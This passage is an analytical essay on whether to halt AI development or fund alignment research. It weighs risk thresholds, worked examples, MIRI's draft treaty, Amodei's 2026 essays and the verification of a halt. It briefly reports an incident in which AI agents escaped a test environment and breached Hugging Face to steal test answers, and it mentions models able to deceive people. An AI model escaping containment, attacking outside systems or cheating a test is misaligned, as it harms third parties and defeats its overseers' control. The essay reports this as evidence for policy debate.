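A halt can also be worthwhile because it gives people time to learn whether AI is dangerous, even if they can't make it any safer. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new system would kill everyone, and a year of testing would expose half of the deadly cases. If people test first and abandon a system that fails, the risk falls to 5 percent. The testing has to come first because nobody could reverse an extinction afterwards.

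Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this kind of learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, for a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may also cause serious harm through misuse. They find that society should adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose if it turns out to be harmful.

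Companies adopt AI too quickly because they don't pay for all the harm they cause. A single rule for every industry helps but usually can't fix this completely. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best policy might combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular industries.

The model supports delaying the use of AI where mistakes would be hard to reverse. It gives weaker support for stopping development, because some of the evidence people are waiting for may come only from building and testing stronger systems.

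### When future generations count

Bostrom's formula can be extended to people who don't exist yet. Let F be the value of all future generations, as a multiple of the value of the long lives that people alive today could have. Extinction destroys both, so each reduction in risk is worth 1 + F times as much. If a delay doesn't otherwise affect future generations, people should keep waiting while the risk is above

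(m₀ − m₁) / [m₀ + r(1 + F)].

The table assumes that the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| Value of future generations | Threshold with Bostrom's death rate | With the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 6% |
| As much as everyone alive | 10% | 3% |
| Ten times as much | 2% | 0.6% |

Waiting may also expose future generations to other dangers, such as nuclear war. If those dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction a year, the last figure rises from 0.6 to about 1.4 percent. Even so, someone who gives future people this much weight should favour a temporary halt at a much lower risk than someone who gives them none.

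Giving future generations more weight doesn't strengthen the case for never building advanced AI in the same way, because they would lose its benefits too. When Jones does this, with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if it does. Part of that increase comes from assuming constant birth rates, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

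Some people doubt that an AI catastrophe would destroy everything of value in the future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that the longtermist argument fits an asteroid, which could end complex life on Earth, much better than it fits AI, because AI systems that killed everyone might survive and spread through space. This weakens the case for a halt only for someone who would value the civilisation those systems created.

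### Why research has a lower threshold

Alignment research can reduce the risk while people keep nearly all of AI's benefits, so it can be worth its cost even if it reduces the risk by much less than a halt would have to. Jones's figures imply that avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $33 trillion to Americans, so an extra $1 billion of research is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.00003 percentage points.

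A one-year halt would cost far more if AI would otherwise raise US growth from 2 to 10 percent. With a $31 trillion economy, the country would lose about $2.5 trillion of income in the first year and almost $40 trillion over ten years, because income would stay below the level it would have reached without the halt. To justify that loss, the halt would have to reduce extinction risk by about 1.2 percentage points. If AI raised growth only to 3 percent, the ten-year loss would be about $3.5 trillion, and a reduction of 0.1 points would be enough. These figures overstate the cost somewhat, since an extra dollar matters less to richer people, but they leave out any lives that earlier medical progress would have saved.

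Suppose a one-year halt would remove a tenth of the extinction risk, and AI would bring 10 percent growth. The halt would be worth its cost if the risk were 20 percent, because it would remove 2 percentage points, but not if the risk were 5 percent, because it would remove only half a point. Even at 5 percent, $1 billion of research would be worthwhile if it removed just one part in 100,000 of the risk. An indefinite halt is harder to justify than a one-year halt or the research, because people would give up AI's benefits for as long as it lasted.

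## Why can people who agree on the risk disagree about funding and halting?

People with similar risk estimates often want opposite policies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats even a 10 percent chance of extinction as enough to justify a global halt. Amodei estimates a 10 to 25 percent chance of any catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, yet he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Much of this disagreement is about how far research can reduce the risk and whether a halt would hold.

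### Same risk, different priorities

Suppose Ana and Ben both put the risk of extinction at 50 percent and think a halt would lower it by 40 percentage points if it held. Ana thinks more alignment research would cut the risk by a tenth, and that a halt has only a 5 percent chance of holding. Ben thinks more research would cut the risk by a hundredth, and that a halt has a 30 percent chance of holding.

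| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that research removes | 0.10 × 50 = 5 points | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points |
| Risk that a halt removes on average | 0.05 × 40 = 2 points | 0.30 × 40 = 12 points |

Ana should prioritize research, and Ben should prioritize a halt. If Ana came to think a halt had more than a 12.5 percent chance of holding, she would switch to Ben's priority without changing her mind about AI.

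These numbers don't yet give either of them a reason to oppose the other's project. At Jones's prices, Ben's half a percentage point is worth about $16 trillion to Americans, so he should still want someone to pay for the research. He has a reason to neglect it only if limited time or money forces him to choose.

Ana could turn against a halt if she thought a failed one would do harm, for example by letting a careless company overtake the careful ones. Suppose a failed halt adds 3 points of risk. A halt attempt is then worth

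Ana: 0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 3 ≈ −0.9 points
Ben: 0.30 × 40 − 0.70 × 3 = 9.9 points.

Ana now wants research without a halt. Someone with her confidence in research and Ben's confidence in a halt should want both. Someone with the least possible confidence in both, who expects research to achieve nothing, should want neither, even if the risk is 50 percent.

### A halt before research

MIRI comes closest to Ben's position, though it spent most of its history on research. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided he was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. In 2020 Soares wrote that a research effort begun three years earlier had "largely failed".

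*MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* explains why the institute was putting policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. They had also found the public and politicians more receptive than expected, which made an international halt look less impossible. In the example's terms, they had lowered their estimate for research and raised their estimate for a halt. They still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but they thought every other plan was worse.

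One person at MIRI disagreed in the same update. They thought that research was the institute's greater strength in the long run, and that technical evidence aimed at government advisers and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

Soares and Yudkowsky go further than the institute's official strategy. They think people should find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting alignment. In October 2026 Soares called on governments to halt training of general-purpose AI and wanted researchers to work on narrow uses such as cancer research, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*.

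MIRI's draft treaty still depends on alignment research, because its suggested conditions for lifting the halt include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years. A halt without alignment research might never meet that condition.

### Both a halt and research

The AI Futures Project wants a halt now and much more safety research. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a slowdown that the United States and China would both verify and that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios (*First look*) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up the finished model.

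In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that the group would first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. It would accept either Plan A or MIRI's treaty as a result. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

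Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how long safety research will take. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help, and expects the work to need many years of slower AI development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks only an international deal can make the risk very small. Lifland therefore supports a long slowdown because he expects research to be slow, whereas Ben would care less about research for the same reason.

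Among donors, Tallinn also backs both courses, with grants to PauseAI as well as to technical research groups.

### How Amodei changed his mind about slowing

Amodei supports safety research and opposes a halt, but he became much keener on slowing AI development during 2026. In June's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. Outside testers would check powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He didn't ask anyone to slow development, and he warned against writing stricter laws before the dangers they addressed had appeared.

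By September, Amodei had decided that companies must slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI was improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked computers unrelated to their task, breaching Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

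He also thought that extra time had become more useful. He wrote that a pause made "little sense" in 2023, because models couldn't yet deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. Current models can, so he thought one or two more years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Someone could move, as he did, from opposing a slowdown to supporting one without raising their risk estimate, because research had become more productive.

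His September plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with China. He said that pacing doesn't mean halting, but according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the most ambitious level of his proposed agreement with China is a full pause. His November rejection of pausing is consistent with this only if he means a pause without China, or one that can't be achieved for now.

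In November he proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's group estimates that the longer waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it in place. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

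### Asking for brakes without using them

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 appealed to people who disagree about whether to slow down. Its signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists at OpenAI and Meta. The statement said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

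Ana and Ben could both sign it. If better inspection tools raised the chance that a halt would hold from 5 to 15 percent, a halt would be worth 6 points to Ana, before counting any harm if it failed. That is more than she expects from alignment research. Ben would gain too, and neither would have to decide yet whether to use the tools. But people who sign for this reason may disagree again once someone proposes a date for slowing down.

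### Doing neither

Some people reject a slowdown and see little need for special research because they don't believe in the danger. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's September essay, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, took the question more seriously and concluded that an AI system would need four capabilities to threaten extinction, and that the threat would develop slowly enough for people to respond.

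Most people who reject both research funding and a halt disagree with Ana and Ben about the risk itself. Rejecting both is much harder to defend at a high risk estimate, because it requires believing that a halt is hopeless and that no affordable research would help. Even then, the research would cost little, and skipping it would do great harm if it could have helped.

### Could inspectors enforce a halt?

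MIRI's draft treaty for a halt would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the scale of many recent models. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips there. People could keep using existing models.

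Limits on chips alone would soon stop working. The amount of computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year as methods improve. If that continued, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip after three years to give the same protection. The treaty would therefore also ban some research into better methods. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

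A limit on the speed of AI development may be harder to verify than a ban. The New Indian Express points out that Cold War treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the building could tell more, which is why both MIRI and Amodei want them there. But to verify a limit on speed, they would have to measure how much AI is contributing to new AI, and nobody has a good way to do that.

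Countries must also want to comply. The newspaper describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two countries decide whether to pause or race. When both prefer a joint pause but fear betrayal, inspections can help. In another case, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. The follower stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. If the model is right, showing China evidence of the danger could do more to bring about a halt than export controls.

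Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. These early reactions support Ana's 5 percent better than Ben's 30. But they are weak evidence about what governments would do after a serious accident, and MIRI's case depends largely on leaders becoming more frightened than they are now.

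### Who bears the cost?

A mistaken halt would harm other people far more than a wasted grant would. MIRI accepts that its treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, expose some secrets to foreign inspectors and hurt financial markets. Amodei says he feels the benefits of AI are urgent partly because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone dying of a disease that AI might soon help cure could accept Ben's numbers and still object to a halt.

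Some companies might gain from restrictions. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep selling the models they already have, but a newcomer couldn't legally train one to match them, which would protect the leaders from competition. But investors value those companies mostly for what they expect them to build, so a long halt would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders far more than it saved them. It is more plausible that large companies would gain from expensive testing rules that a rich company can follow and a small one can't.

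### The evidence a government needs

Donors can act on a private guess, but a legislator has to justify a halt to people who don't share her estimate of the risk. Suppose she agrees with Ben, while many voters accept the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent. Even if a halt were certain to hold and removed four fifths of the risk, it would lower the risk by only 0.3 percentage points by those voters' estimate. On the figures for fast AI-driven growth, a one-year halt has to remove about 1.2 points to be worth its cost. Those voters could reasonably call the halt a bad law, even if she is sincere.

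In his June essay, Amodei argued for collecting evidence before passing strict laws. He had supported laws that made companies disclose their safety tests and incidents, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. He thought rules written too early could waste most of a company's safety effort on requirements that turn out not to matter.

MIRI replies that convincing evidence may come too late. Researchers can't reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a company has trained one that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires far more intrusive inspections. This is a strong objection to waiting for proof, but it doesn't remove the need for public evidence altogether, since some evidence arrives before a disaster. The Hugging Face attack, for example, did little economic damage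 but still changed the mind of the head of a frontier company.

People also disagree about who should provide the evidence. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in". Under that standard, companies need the public's consent before they impose a risk of death on everyone. Someone who starts from the freedom to do research would instead ask governments to prove the danger before restricting research. Ana and Ben can't tell from their estimates which starting point is fairer.

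### Can people reverse a mistake?

A donor can stop funding a bad project next year. MIRI argues that a halt is also reversible, because world leaders could end it early if alignment turned out to be easy, whereas nobody could undo the creation of a hostile superintelligence. It therefore wants governments to prepare for a halt that lasts decades.

But people who die while waiting for a cure don't get another chance. Leaders might also struggle to decide when to resume development, and MIRI's own update says regulators may find it hard to recognise when it has become safe. The treaty's possible conditions for resuming also cover misuse, and leaders could add unemployment and concentrated power. Each extra condition gives people a reason to extend the halt after alignment is solved.

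Making a halt easy to lift also makes it easy to break. MIRI would leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI, and admits that a country could use them to restart development quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That would give other countries much longer to respond to cheating, but it would also make a mistaken halt much harder to undo.

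### Does safety funding make racing look acceptable?

Supporters of a halt have reason to be wary of safety work when companies use it to justify continuing development. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can set a good example, and that this makes other companies race too. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so the example doesn't justify the extra speed.

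The same worry could apply to grants. Suppose Ben thinks new research funding would reassure politicians and lower the chance of a lasting halt from 30 to 28 percent. That would reduce safety by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points, more than the 0.5 points he expects the research to add, so Ben should oppose the funding. If Ana's estimate fell by the same amount, from 5 to 3 percent, she would also count a loss of 0.8 points, but she would still expect the research to add 5.

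Amodei replies that responsible companies can raise standards across the industry. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. His reply shows how one company can spread a practice, but not that the practices are good enough.

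Research can also make a halt more likely. If it uncovers dangers that raise Ben's chance of a halt from 30 to 32 percent, he gains 0.8 points on top of the 0.5. Amodei based part of his case for slowing down on outside evaluators' investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on the research. A method that makes a model seem well behaved could encourage a company to release it, while a test that exposes deception could give a legislator grounds to block the release. Ben can therefore fund the tests without funding such methods.

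### Why testing rules can make sense at low risk

Compulsory testing can be justified at a much lower level of risk than a halt can. By Jones's figures, someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent should support a $1 billion testing programme if it removes about 1/12,500 of that risk. The same person would reject a one-year halt under fast growth, because the halt would have to remove more than three times the entire risk to justify its cost.

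The delay that tests cause can be a greater loss than their expense. If tests held back AI progress by a week, then under the same assumptions they would need to reduce risk by roughly 0.02 percentage points, or a sixteenth of the superforecasters' figure, to be worthwhile. That is a much harder standard to meet, so a supporter of light regulation should care a lot about how quickly testers work.

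Tests can also prevent harms unrelated to extinction. In September 2026 the sponsors of three state AI laws warned that models beyond their developers' control could endanger digital infrastructure and other essential systems (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). A voter who thinks extinction is impossible can still support a law for that reason. MIRI similarly says a halt would also reduce misuse and sudden unemployment. But those benefits have to outweigh the loss of all the stronger models that would have been safe.

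A testing law lets a company continue if its model passes, while a halt stops every company. But a law requiring proof that a superintelligence would never resist human control would work as an indefinite halt, because nobody knows how to provide that proof today. If the standard were so low that every model passed, the law would do nothing for someone as worried as Ben, and might reassure people who ought to be worried. Lifland accepts that officials will have to make disputed judgements about where to draw the line, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature, but he still prefers this to letting companies judge their own products.

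### What American bills and voters favour

American legislators have proposed both a halt, in the Sanders and Casar bill, and compulsory audits, in a federal bill called GAAIA. GAAIA would make companies hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophe are adequate. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the June 2026 text gave nobody the power to make a company follow the auditors' advice. That made it weaker than Amodei's June proposal, under which the government could block a model.

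State laws have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers reveal how they manage serious risks, and Illinois' SB 315 adds audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans. Amodei wants a federal law that lets states go further in most areas and keeps companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law. Representative Josh Gottheimer backed the employees' statement in August and called for mandatory rules on national security, infrastructure and biosecurity (Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026).

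Public opinion looks more favourable to a halt than Congress does. In a September poll, 68 percent of likely voters supported the Sanders and Casar bill, and many of them presumably have no precise risk estimate. But the poll doesn't show how much income or medical progress they would give up for it, or for how long. In 2023, AI researchers agreed much more on giving safety research higher priority than on slowing progress. The voters and the researchers answered different questions three years apart, so the gap between them may be smaller than it looks.
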